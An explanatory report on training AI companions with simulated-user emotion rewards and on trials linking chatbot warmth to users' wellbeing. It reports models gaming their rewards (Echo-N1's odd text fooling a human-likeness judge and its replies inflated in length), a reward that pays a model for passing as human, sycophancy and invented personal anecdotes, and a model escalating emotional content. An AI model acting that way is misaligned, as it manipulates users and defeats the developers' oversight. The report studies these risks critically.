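A developer who wants to reward a model for how users feel, instead of for their approval, needs a score for those feelings after every training conversation. In recent systems, a second language model plays the user and scores that character's feelings.

Rewarding a dialogue system for its users' emotions is an older idea. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, tried it on a simulated bus-information service. They trained a detector on 50 recorded dialogues to estimate the probability that a caller's mood was negative, neutral or positive. On turns where the detector had signs such as interruptions, the system earned −5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive). It also gained 20 points for finding the bus and lost 10 for failing. The best version, which also penalised repeated questions and interruptions,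 raised the success rate from 92.4% to 94.3%. Mood was mainly useful as a sign that the system had misunderstood the caller. Only 10 of the 517 labelled turns were positive.

In *RLVER* (July 2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained a small language model solely to raise the emotion score of simulated people who came to it with their troubles. The name stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards.

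### One training conversation

The simulator comes from SAGE, a system Tencent researchers built to test models' social skills. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, simulates the user.

1. A language model invents a person from three lines of everyday talk and a few character traits. One example is Li Jiajun, an impatient singing teacher of 28 who stays up too late reading. The model also writes a background story, which covers what went wrong, what the person has already tried, and which replies would please or annoy them.
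2. The character gets one of eight hidden aims, such as receiving advice, being listened to or being praised. It may hint at the aim but must not state it.
3. The character describes its trouble, and the model in training replies. The model's instructions tell it that it is chatting with a friend, and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.
4. DeepSeek-V3 works out what the reply meant, whether it served the hidden aim, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then changes the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
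5. The new score sets the tone of the character's next message. Below 40 the character responds negatively. At 100 it says thank you and goodbye.
6. The conversation ends when the score reaches the top or bottom, or when the turns run out. The reward is the last score divided by 100, so a character who finishes at 72 earns the model 0.72.

The simulator's instructions define the score as a blend of emotion and participation, meaning how much the character enjoys the conversation and how engaged they are in it. The reward therefore measures the quality of the conversation more than how the character's life is going. It does avoid one fault of Chai's engagement reward, because the model is not penalised when a fully satisfied character leaves.

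### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. They used 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing.

The researchers compared two learning algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far a single update can move the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs several conversations (four here) from the same starting point and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. The researchers used each algorithm to train one version that replied directly and one that had to write out its reasoning first.

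| Model | Average final score | Ended at 100 | Ended below 10 | Average score in small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
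| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version almost matched GPT-4o in emotional conversations, and its other abilities changed little. Its score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and from 70.4 to 68.6 on a test of following instructions, but rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on a test of writing code.

The comparison with GPT-4o makes the small model look better than it is, because DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both its training and the test. The larger models presumably had not been trained with DeepSeek-V3 as the user. The small model also improved at small talk, which was not part of its training, but still scored about 20 points below the larger models.

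Training also changed the style of the replies. The researchers used a language model to score each version from −5 (offers solutions) to +5 (offers empathy). The original model was well towards the solutions end, and the best version reached +4.08.

### Does the score resist gaming?

Wang and colleagues claim that their reward avoids much of the gaming that affects ordinary reward models. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number for each reply, whereas the simulator also outputs reasons for each change in the emotion score, which a developer can read. The characters also want different things, so no single reply will please them all.

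"Verifiable" is a strong word for this reward. In mathematics, a program can check an answer against the known solution. Here a developer can check only that the score follows from DeepSeek-V3's account of the character's feelings, and that account is one model's opinion. SAGE's scores reportedly correlate strongly with established psychological measures of empathy. That is good evidence about the models compared at the time, but the correlation may not hold once a model is trained to raise the score.

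Some reward models give higher scores to longer replies, so the researchers tracked reply length to check for this kind of gaming. The best version's replies grew longer only after its scores had risen, so length is unlikely to explain the gains.

Their other evidence is that praise and "deep empathy" became much more common during training while advice stayed rare. They describe advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward kept the model from exploiting. But praise can be a shortcut too, and their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about oneself. In one example from their instructions for classifying replies, the supporter recalls crying under the quilt in the last year of high school. A language model that said this would be making it up. In a sample conversation, the version trained to reply directly offers to "grab a bite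 later" with the user. The reward may not have caused this, since the model's instructions had cast it as a friend, but nothing in the reward discouraged it.

The standard characters were also easy to please. According to the researchers, they may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't address their hidden aim. On a set of test replies, their score rose 52.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% for a stricter simulator whose characters revealed less and insisted on their aims. With the stricter characters, the best version's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. This doesn't prove that the model was gaming the reward, because stricter characters would lower any model's score.

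Making the simulated users harder to please did not help. A model trained on the stricter users scored 44.7 against them, 15 points below the model trained on the easy ones. The researchers suggest that a weak model rarely pleased the strict users, and so had little success to learn from.

### Rewarding the better of several replies

Another system from July 2025, LUSTER, compares replies to the same message. It helps people with practical tasks that involve searching a database, so it is not a companion. But *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that a companion could use.

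LUSTER writes several replies to one message, and a user simulator produces the user's next message and emotion for each. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. To calculate each reply's reward, the system subtracts the group's average from the reply's value, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). If every reply leads to the same value, the system discards the group because it offers nothing to learn from.

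Suppose four replies to a calm user lead to emotion scores of +1, 0, 0 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best reply's reward, its distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, is about 1.41. If the user is furious and the replies lead to 0, −1, −1 and −1, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the best reply's reward is about 1.73. Calming an angry user to neutral can therefore get a higher reward than making a calm user happy.

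The reward compares each reply with the other replies and ignores how the user felt before. If a cheerful user's emotion scores after the four replies are also 0, −1, −1 and −1, the first reply still gets a reward of 1.73, although the user has become less happy. This is sensible when the reply has to deliver bad news, such as that the hotel is full, but it means a high reward doesn't show that the user feels better than before.

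LUSTER also gives a second reward, based on the whole conversation, for completing the task. Feng and colleagues report that the emotional signals improved task success and users' sentiment ratings overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. In conversations with human evaluators, the main differences appeared when the system clarified something, repaired a misunderstanding or closed the conversation. A companion has no equivalent of a completed booking, so it lacks this second reward to balance the emotional one.

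### Echo-N1, trained for companionship

Zhang, Sun and colleagues at NatureSelect (*Echo-N1*, December 2025) trained a companion with rewards from judges that read the conversation, rather than from a simulated user's mood. They started with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained it on companion and role-play dialogues, and then used reinforcement learning with two rewards.

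The empathy reward compares each reply with a middling reference answer written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model infers from the conversation what sort of person the user is and what they need now. The reply earns 1 if the judge prefers it and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues chose not to ask users what they want, because someone who says they like enthusiasm may prefer calm, practical help when under stress. That is plausible, but it means the judge's inference can override the user's own view of what they need.

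The companion receives the other reward when a second judge classifies its reply as human. This trains the companion to be mistaken for a person, which works against any notice telling users they are talking to an AI.

Echo-N1 shows how a companion can game its reward. At first the team used leading general-purpose models to judge whether a reply sounded human. The reward kept rising while the companion produced strange text that the judge wrongly accepted as human. When the team collected these replies as a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5% of them correctly and GPT-5 classified 28.1% correctly.

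The team then trained its own judges. One that was given only the reply classified 90.6% of the strange texts correctly, but training against it produced a companion that sounded natural and ignored logic. A judge that was also given the conversation classified 31.3% correctly, but it was the only one the team found usable for training.

The same thing happened with empathy. A conventional reward model, WorldPM, chose the better reply in 98% of test cases, compared with 93.3% for the team's own judge. But when the companion was trained against WorldPM, its replies soon reached the maximum length. Good replies in WorldPM's training data tended to be longer, and the companion learned to exploit this pattern. Comparing replies with a reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but did not remove it. A reward can look accurate on a fixed test and still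 fail once a model optimises against it, so SAGE's correlation with psychological measures is not enough to show that it resists gaming.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise SAGE for letting one system both play the user and score the reply, which they think invites collusion. In their own test, one model plays the user without access to the scoring criteria, another directs the story, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the replies. In 30 difficult cases, the original Qwen model succeeded in none and Echo-N1 in 14, though a case-by-case chart in the same paper appears to show 17. Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial companion model, succeeded in four.

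Separating the roles does not make the scores independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers used in training, judged the test and got the highest score on it. Echo-N1 was good at helping characters see their situation differently but, surprisingly for a model trained on empathy, it usually failed to give them the emotional acceptance they wanted first. Its score on the team's test of memory, consistency and common sense also fell from 45.5 to 34.6, mainly because of the role-play training that came before the reinforcement learning.

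### Levels, changes and rises

A developer with an emotion score must still decide which part of it to reward. The analysis below covers possible rewards. It is not a finding about RLVER, LUSTER or Echo-N1, none of which bases its reward only on increases in the score.

Call the score at the start e₀ and the scores after each reply e₁, e₂ and so on up to e_T. RLVER's experiments reward the final level, e_T. Suppose a developer rewards every change instead, counting falls as negative. The total is

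(e₁ − e₀) + (e₂ − e₁) + … + (e_T − e_T₋₁) = e_T − e₀.

Intermediate changes in the emotion score cancel out, so the companion gets no net reward for upsetting the user and then consoling them. Since the companion can't choose how the user feels on arrival, this reward favours the same conversations as a reward based on the final score.

A developer might instead reward rises and ignore falls, perhaps to avoid penalising the companion when a user has bad news to tell. The total reward is then e_T − e₀ plus the combined size of all the falls, so the companion can earn a point for each point of distress it causes and then relieves.

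| Path of the score | Final level | All changes | Rises only | Level after every reply, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 → 60 → 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 60 → 40 → 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 → 70 → 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 150 |
| 60 → 60 → 60 → 60 → 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

If the reward counts only rises in the score, a companion that upsets a user, lowering their score from 60 to 40, and then restores it to 60 gets the same 20 points as one that raises it from 60 to 80. It could also repeat the cycle, for example by making a jealous remark and then apologising tenderly. Penalising falls at half the rate of rises would reduce the net reward for each cycle from 20 points to 10, but not eliminate it.

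Adding up the level after every reply discourages the dip but favours long conversations, since four replies at a steady 60 earn twice as much as two. Shi and Yu's formula has a mild form of this fault. Ignoring the discount they applied to later rewards, two turns in which the caller was certainly delighted would earn as much as finding the bus. But their callers were seldom delighted, and conversations became shorter.

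LUSTER's emotional reward does not encourage the system to upset users so that it can relieve them later, because it treats each reply as a separate episode. A reply that upsets the user scores lower than the alternatives and gets no credit for the relief that follows.

The cancellation also depends on counting every fall, including those between sessions. Suppose a woman arrives at 50 every evening and leaves at 80. A companion rewarded for the change within each session gets 30 points a day, or 900 in a month, because the reward leaves out her falls between sessions. If the first conversation had lifted her to 80 for good, the companion would have got only 30 points in all. De Freitas found that users feel less lonely after each chat but no less lonely the next day, which resembles the higher-scoring pattern. A developer could avoid this problem by scoring how she feels when she arrives,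 before the companion has said anything.

### What a simulated user leaves out

Each of RLVER's simulated characters exists for only a handful of replies, so the reward can't distinguish lasting relief from relief that fades by the next morning. The characters also can't become dependent on the companion, because they have no sleep or friendships to lose and never return for another conversation. A longer simulation could add all of these, but a language model would then have to generate the ways a person changes over months of use. Without data from real users to check those changes against, the developer would be training the companion on unverified predictions.

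The score also doesn't measure whether the comfort was warranted. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes it did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. In another 57, it wants praise for what it did. The score doesn't reward only flattery, because 66 characters want help to reflect on themselves and another 66 want a critical analysis of what went wrong. But it always judges a response by what the character wants to hear. In real life, people who wrongly think themselves blameless are the least likely to want criticism, and a model that has learned to detect hidden aims will withhold it. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to tell users apart in a similar way.

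In one of RLVER's sample conversations, a character says his boss cut him off in a meeting and told him his idea lacked depth. The character's hidden aim is to receive sincere praise and support. Over four replies, the trained model tells him that he stayed true to his professional judgement and that speaking up was leadership. It also mentions that he could rethink his approach. It never asks what the idea was, though the boss may have been right about it as well as rude. The praise would suit the character's aim equally well either way.

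A developer could add the missing fact to the simulation. The background stories already describe the causes of each conflict, so they could also record whether the character was at fault, and any reply that denied it could receive zero reward. Researchers could test whether training on emotion makes a model more sycophantic by giving it, before and after training, the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. If the model sided with those posters more often after training, the training would be the cause.

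## Four weeks with a warmer or colder model: the British trials

RLVER's simulated characters exist for only one conversation, so they can't be used to measure how people feel a month later. Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran two trials to test whether a companion that people enjoy today also benefits them over the following weeks. The 3,534 British adults who took part talked to the same language model set to different levels of warmth.

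### How the researchers adjusted warmth

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a particular trait. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, changing the activations *h* to *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ (lambda) sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

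To find the vector, the team used language models to write nearly 16,000 training examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They then trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the replies felt steadily warmer as the vector's strength increased, and that they still made sense.

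Written instructions can also make a model warm or cold, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. Without this stability, participants with a cold model could have made it friendlier by asking.

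The vector also made the model more sycophantic. The model's average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Warmer models therefore probably agreed with people more, so the trials cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### What the participants did

In the main trial, 1,996 of the 2,028 people who signed up had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomly assigned each participant either to discuss personal matters, such as health, careers and relationships, or to debate British policy with a model that argued in favour of each proposal. Separately, they randomised whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

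Participants earned £12 an hour to talk to their model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, a total of 20 conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and similar shares dropped out of each group. If people who disliked the cold models had left early, the results would have made those models look better than they were.

In the single-exposure study, 1,506 other people from the same pool had only one study session with a model and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers did not assign people to studies at random.

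### Liking faded while wanting grew

The main analysis compared the two positive strengths with the two negative ones. Most ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warmer models minus colder ones, in points | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 | the gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no clear difference) | the gap stayed about the same |
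| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | rose in all groups, faster with warmer models |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 | fell in all groups, faster with warmer models |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | no clear change after the first week |

Warmer models lost most of their lead in engagingness because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation while those of the colder models rose by 0.19. People got used to the warmth and also came to like a plainer assistant, so first impressions overstated the warmer models' appeal.

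The researchers used sadness at the end of each week as their main measure of wanting. This sadness grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. The rise may reflect the approaching end of the study as well as growing attachment. Attachment also deepens in good friendships and marriages after the early excitement has worn off, but people in those relationships usually come to understand each other better. The participants felt less understood as the weeks went on.

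Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, because someone can be sorry that a holiday is over without craving another. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% of participants did it. They had reported far more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9).

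But many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, so the average difference in goodbyes between warmer and colder models was not statistically significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

The evidence from stated intentions is clearer. After a month with a warmer model, people rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a colder one. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised this intention by 7.50 points. A single conversation had no clear effect on the intention a month later. So repeated use of a warm model seems to create some of the demand for warm models. A company could mistake that demand for evidence that it was meeting an existing need.

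### Better moods, unchanged health

Participants who discussed personal matters also rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. Adjusting for their mood beforehand, those with warmer models felt 2.53 points more positive afterwards than those with colder ones. This gain shrank over the month, as mood after talking to a warmer model declined by 0.12 points per session. The decline of 0.04 points with colder models was too small to distinguish from no change.

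To measure lasting effects, the researchers had participants complete standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. They express differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A gain of 0.10 SD would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

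People with warmer and colder models did not differ on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Those with warmer models scored 0.04 SD higher on social health, but the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so this could easily be chance. Both intervals are narrow, which makes a large benefit or harm from warmth unlikely, at least for this amount of use.

After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). To learn whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to a model only once. They report no clear change for personal topics (+0.01 SD) and a gain of 0.09 SD for political ones. They suggest that participants could have spent the time they gave to personal conversations on something that did them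 more good.

At least one of the three numbers the paper prints for the political gain must be wrong. It gives an estimate of 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. A standard interval of this kind is centred on the estimate, but the midpoint of this one is 0.165.

The error is probably in the interval. If the political group gained 0.09 SD and the personal group 0.01, the difference is 0.08, close to the 0.06 in the randomised comparison. A political gain of 0.165 would make the difference about 0.155. If the correct interval is as wide as the one for personal topics, it runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.15. The gain is above zero on either reading, but its exact size is unreliable.

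### What "one in 23" and "one in 11" mean

Averages can hide people who respond differently, so the researchers also calculated each participant's trends in liking and wanting. Liking was based on how engaging and likeable they found the model each day, and wanting was based on their weekly sadness.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| rose | rose | 45.2% |
| fell | fell | 18.1% |
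| rose | fell | 13.8% |
| fell | rose | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues call the last pattern a signal of "dependency formation", but their measure doesn't support so strong a label. They counted only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point was grouped with people who changed a lot. They did not assess whether these participants needed the model, neglected other people or would have struggled to stop using it.

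The harm figures use an epidemiological measure called the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups. For warmer models compared with colder ones it is 23, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, that implies that about 25% of people with warmer models and 21% of those with colder ones showed the pattern. The number needed to harm is also 23 for personal topics compared with political ones.

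The number is 11 for people who had both a warmer model and personal topics, compared with people who had neither. That is a difference of about 9 percentage points (roughly 27% against 18%). It is close to the sum of the two separate differences, so the effects of warmth and personal talk seem to add together without amplifying each other.

The evidence for the combined figure is also stronger than for warmth alone. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase, and the p-value was 0.002 for the combined figure and 0.025 for warmth. In a two-sided test, the p-value for warmth would be about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

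### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

Participants rated the model most engaging at a strength of 0.5, where they also felt most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future. The warmest setting scored lower on all three measures. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. A chatbot that makes a great show of emotion or claims to have lived through something may seem false in a similar way.

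Users dislike extreme warmth, which gives companies a reason to avoid it, but this does not protect users from moderate warmth. A company that adjusted a companion to get the highest ratings would end up near the setting that also produced the most attachment, with no warning from users.

The team also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by nearly one point a year on a 10-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28. This suggests that ordinary assistants were approaching the range with the strongest pull. It is uncertain how close they were, because the trials tested only strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the warmer side, and the peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

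### Memory mattered less than warmth

In the British trial, memory had no clear effect on how much people liked the model or on their health, though it made them see the model slightly more as a friend (+2.98 points). Preventing a companion from remembering its users might therefore do little to limit attachment. When asked whether the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory averaged 83.6, compared with 33.0 for the rest. Among people whose model had no memory, a warmer model made them 13.2 points more inclined to think it remembered.

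A newer trial at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a questionnaire-based profile for another, and had no personal information for the third. Participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. In a pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations without being asked to, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. Even a team that only wants to offer advice may therefore need to check for such escalation.

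Warmth also affected what people believed about AI. After four weeks, participants with warmer models rated AI assistants 11.01 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.93 points higher on actually being conscious and having feelings. A single conversation did not change beliefs about actual consciousness and feelings. Most participants still thought that AI is not really conscious.

### How far the results reach

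Most of these effects are small. Warmth moved ratings by 2 to 15 points out of 100, and the effects on sadness, mood and future intentions were in the lower half of that range. Small average effects can still matter in a product with millions of users, but they do not mean a typical user is in trouble.

The participants were a cross-section of British adults who talked for a few minutes a day because researchers paid them. People who seek out a companion and spend hours with it may react differently. In particular, the trials provide little evidence about users in a crisis, because the researchers could not ethically have exposed such users to a model that might harm them.

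Llama-3.1-70B was also far smaller than the leading models of its time, and those models have since improved. A more capable companion might give better support and so produce a benefit that this one did not, but it might equally be better at creating attachment.

The most important limit is which comparisons were randomised. Within the four-week trial, participants were randomly assigned to warm or cold models, so it is reasonable to attribute differences between the models to the steering vector. The month-long and single-session groups were not randomised against each other and may have differed in other ways. No group was randomly assigned to go without AI, so the finding of no benefit applies to extra warmth and doesn't show whether having either kind of companion is better than having none.

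### Talking about problems compared with other talk

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter trial with 2,302 British adults. Several of the researchers also worked on the four-week trials, so the two projects are not fully independent. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies.

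Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. But the advice brought no measurable advantage in wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group (−0.09 on a combined score). At the follow-up, the groups were about the same (−0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04).

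The lower wellbeing does not mean the advice was bad. Hobbies are a pleasant subject, and talking about them had given people a lift, which also faded. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes talking about a failing marriage might well feel worse for an hour even if the advice was excellent. Participants who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and start to feel better.

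*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers warn that a holiday or the change of season could explain both changes.

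With time spent held constant, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Holding time constant complicates these comparisons, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People with the expressive voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot and text users spent 4.35, so the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

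In all three trials, people who talked about personal matters did worse on at least one measure than people who talked about something else. The differences were tiny, and in Luettgau and colleagues' trial they disappeared within weeks. Even so, the trials don't support the assumption that an ordinary assistant does the most good when users confide in it.

### People who chose a companion

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who talked longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even allowing for their starting levels. Although the trial was randomised, it didn't assign participants a number of minutes, so this finding is correlational and can't show whether the extra minutes did any harm.

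The Stanford study of Character.AI users is entirely correlational. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the app. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, though 51.0% described their chatbot with a word such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

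People whose main reason for using the app was companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (coefficient −0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). The difference was larger among those who used the app intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Overall, however, more intensive users reported higher wellbeing. Someone's reason for using a companion is therefore a better guide to their wellbeing than how much they use it.

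Some accounts of this study go further than the data. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that many people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study surveyed people only once, so it cannot show that using AI made them lonelier. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives had lower wellbeing and were more likely to use the app for companionship. They found no evidence that this use strengthened or weakened the link between a small social circle and low wellbeing.

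Such a result could arise even if the companion were harmless. In an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely and rate their wellbeing at 4 out of 10, while the other 800 rate theirs at 7. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a companion that has no effect on anyone. Average wellbeing is then 5.3 among the 180 users and 6.6 among the 820 non-users. Even if the companion raised every user's wellbeing by half a point, users would average only 5.8, so it would still look harmful in a survey.

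The finding on disclosure is open to the same doubt. Between people, confiding usually goes with closer relationships and better wellbeing, whereas on Character.AI it went with lower wellbeing. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to serious problems. But people with more troubles also have more to disclose, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot responded well.

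Loneliness and chatbot use can also each increase the other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research suggesting that lonely people turn to chatbots and may become lonelier as a result. A study that follows the same people over time can show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both.

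Researchers can also run a quasi-experiment, comparing people who start using a companion with similar people who do not, as the study of changes in Reddit users' writing did. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Talayeh Aledavood stresses that the effects depend heavily on context. She warns users not to assume that what feels good now will benefit them in the long term.

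Randomised trials avoid these selection problems, but they assign modest amounts of use to people who mostly did not ask for it, and they rarely last longer than a month. A trial like the British one would probably miss any harm to a small group of isolated people who use companions for hours every night, though a survey of users might detect it. The lack of average harm in the trials is therefore consistent with the poor wellbeing of some heavy users.

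A practical way to combine the strengths of both would be to recruit lonely people who want a companion and randomly give half of them access now and the rest in three months. The participants would be the people most likely to use the product, and those still waiting would provide the comparison.

### Relief that does not add up

De Freitas found that a caring chatbot relieves loneliness until the next day, and the British participants also felt better after talking to a warm model. The two sets of results seem to conflict mostly because the British health questionnaires covered weeks.

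If the 2.53-point gain in mood lasted two hours, it would raise the average over 16 waking hours by about 0.3 points, which is too little for a questionnaire to detect. If mood returns to its starting level by morning, 20 conversations produce 20 short gains but no upward trend. The gains would add up only if something carried over from one day to the next, such as better sleep, a repaired friendship or a new habit.

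A companion could also displace or devalue things that have lasting benefits. Kirk and colleagues think displacement describes their results better than addiction, because people spent the time on something that was pleasant at first but had no lasting benefit. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had talked to a neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The conversations may also have made them think worse of the people they complained about.

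The chaplain Greg Epstein saw De Freitas's result as a sign of addictive technology. Evidence that people keep returning even as they benefit less would support him. About a quarter of the British participants moved in that direction. They came to like the model less but became sadder when the conversations ended, though many of them may have changed only slightly.

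## When comfort leaves the problem in place: companions and users in distress

Relief that fades by morning does no harm to someone who has had a dull day, but repeated relief can help keep an anxiety disorder going. Clinicians call the behaviour that provides this relief "accommodation", and they know it mainly from families. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) borrowed the term for *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an audit of how chatbots reply to people in distress, but they measured something different.

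### How reassurance keeps anxiety going

*A Systematic Review of Therapeutic Process Factors in Mental Health Treatment* describes family accommodation as what relatives do to spare a child anxiety or help the child avoid what causes it. Examples are needless reassurance and changes to the family's routine.

Suppose a woman's heart races and she fears a heart attack, though her doctor has found nothing wrong. She asks her husband whether she is all right, he says yes, and her fear drops. The relief rewards her for asking, so next time she asks sooner, and she never learns that the fear would have faded without an answer. Avoidance works the same way. If he does the shopping because she once panicked in a supermarket, she has a calm afternoon but no chance to learn that she can cope there. In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), patients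 instead face what they fear without performing a ritual or asking for reassurance.

Most of the evidence comes from OCD, in which people have intrusive fears and repeat certain acts to relieve them. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reviewed 17 studies of accommodation, such as relatives taking part in rituals or giving reassurance, and 16 found that it correlated with the severity of the disorder. In one study, relatives' participation in rituals had a correlation of 0.54 with compulsions, but in another, accommodation had a correlation of only 0.18 with cleaning compulsions. Reassurance is very common, and in *A cross-sectional study of insight and family accommodation in pediatric obsessive-compulsive disorder*, 19 of 35 parents gave one of the two highest ratings when asked about providing it.

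These correlations don't show which came first, because relatives of very anxious people have more reason to reassure them. Studies that follow patients through treatment are more informative. According to *Closing the Gap for Children with OCD*, young people whose families accommodated more before treatment benefited less from it, and high accommodation went with worse symptoms a year afterwards. It also cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies with 1,727 young people, in which family-based treatment reduced symptoms and accommodation. That treatment also dealt with blame and conflict at home, so these results don't show how much reassuring less helped.

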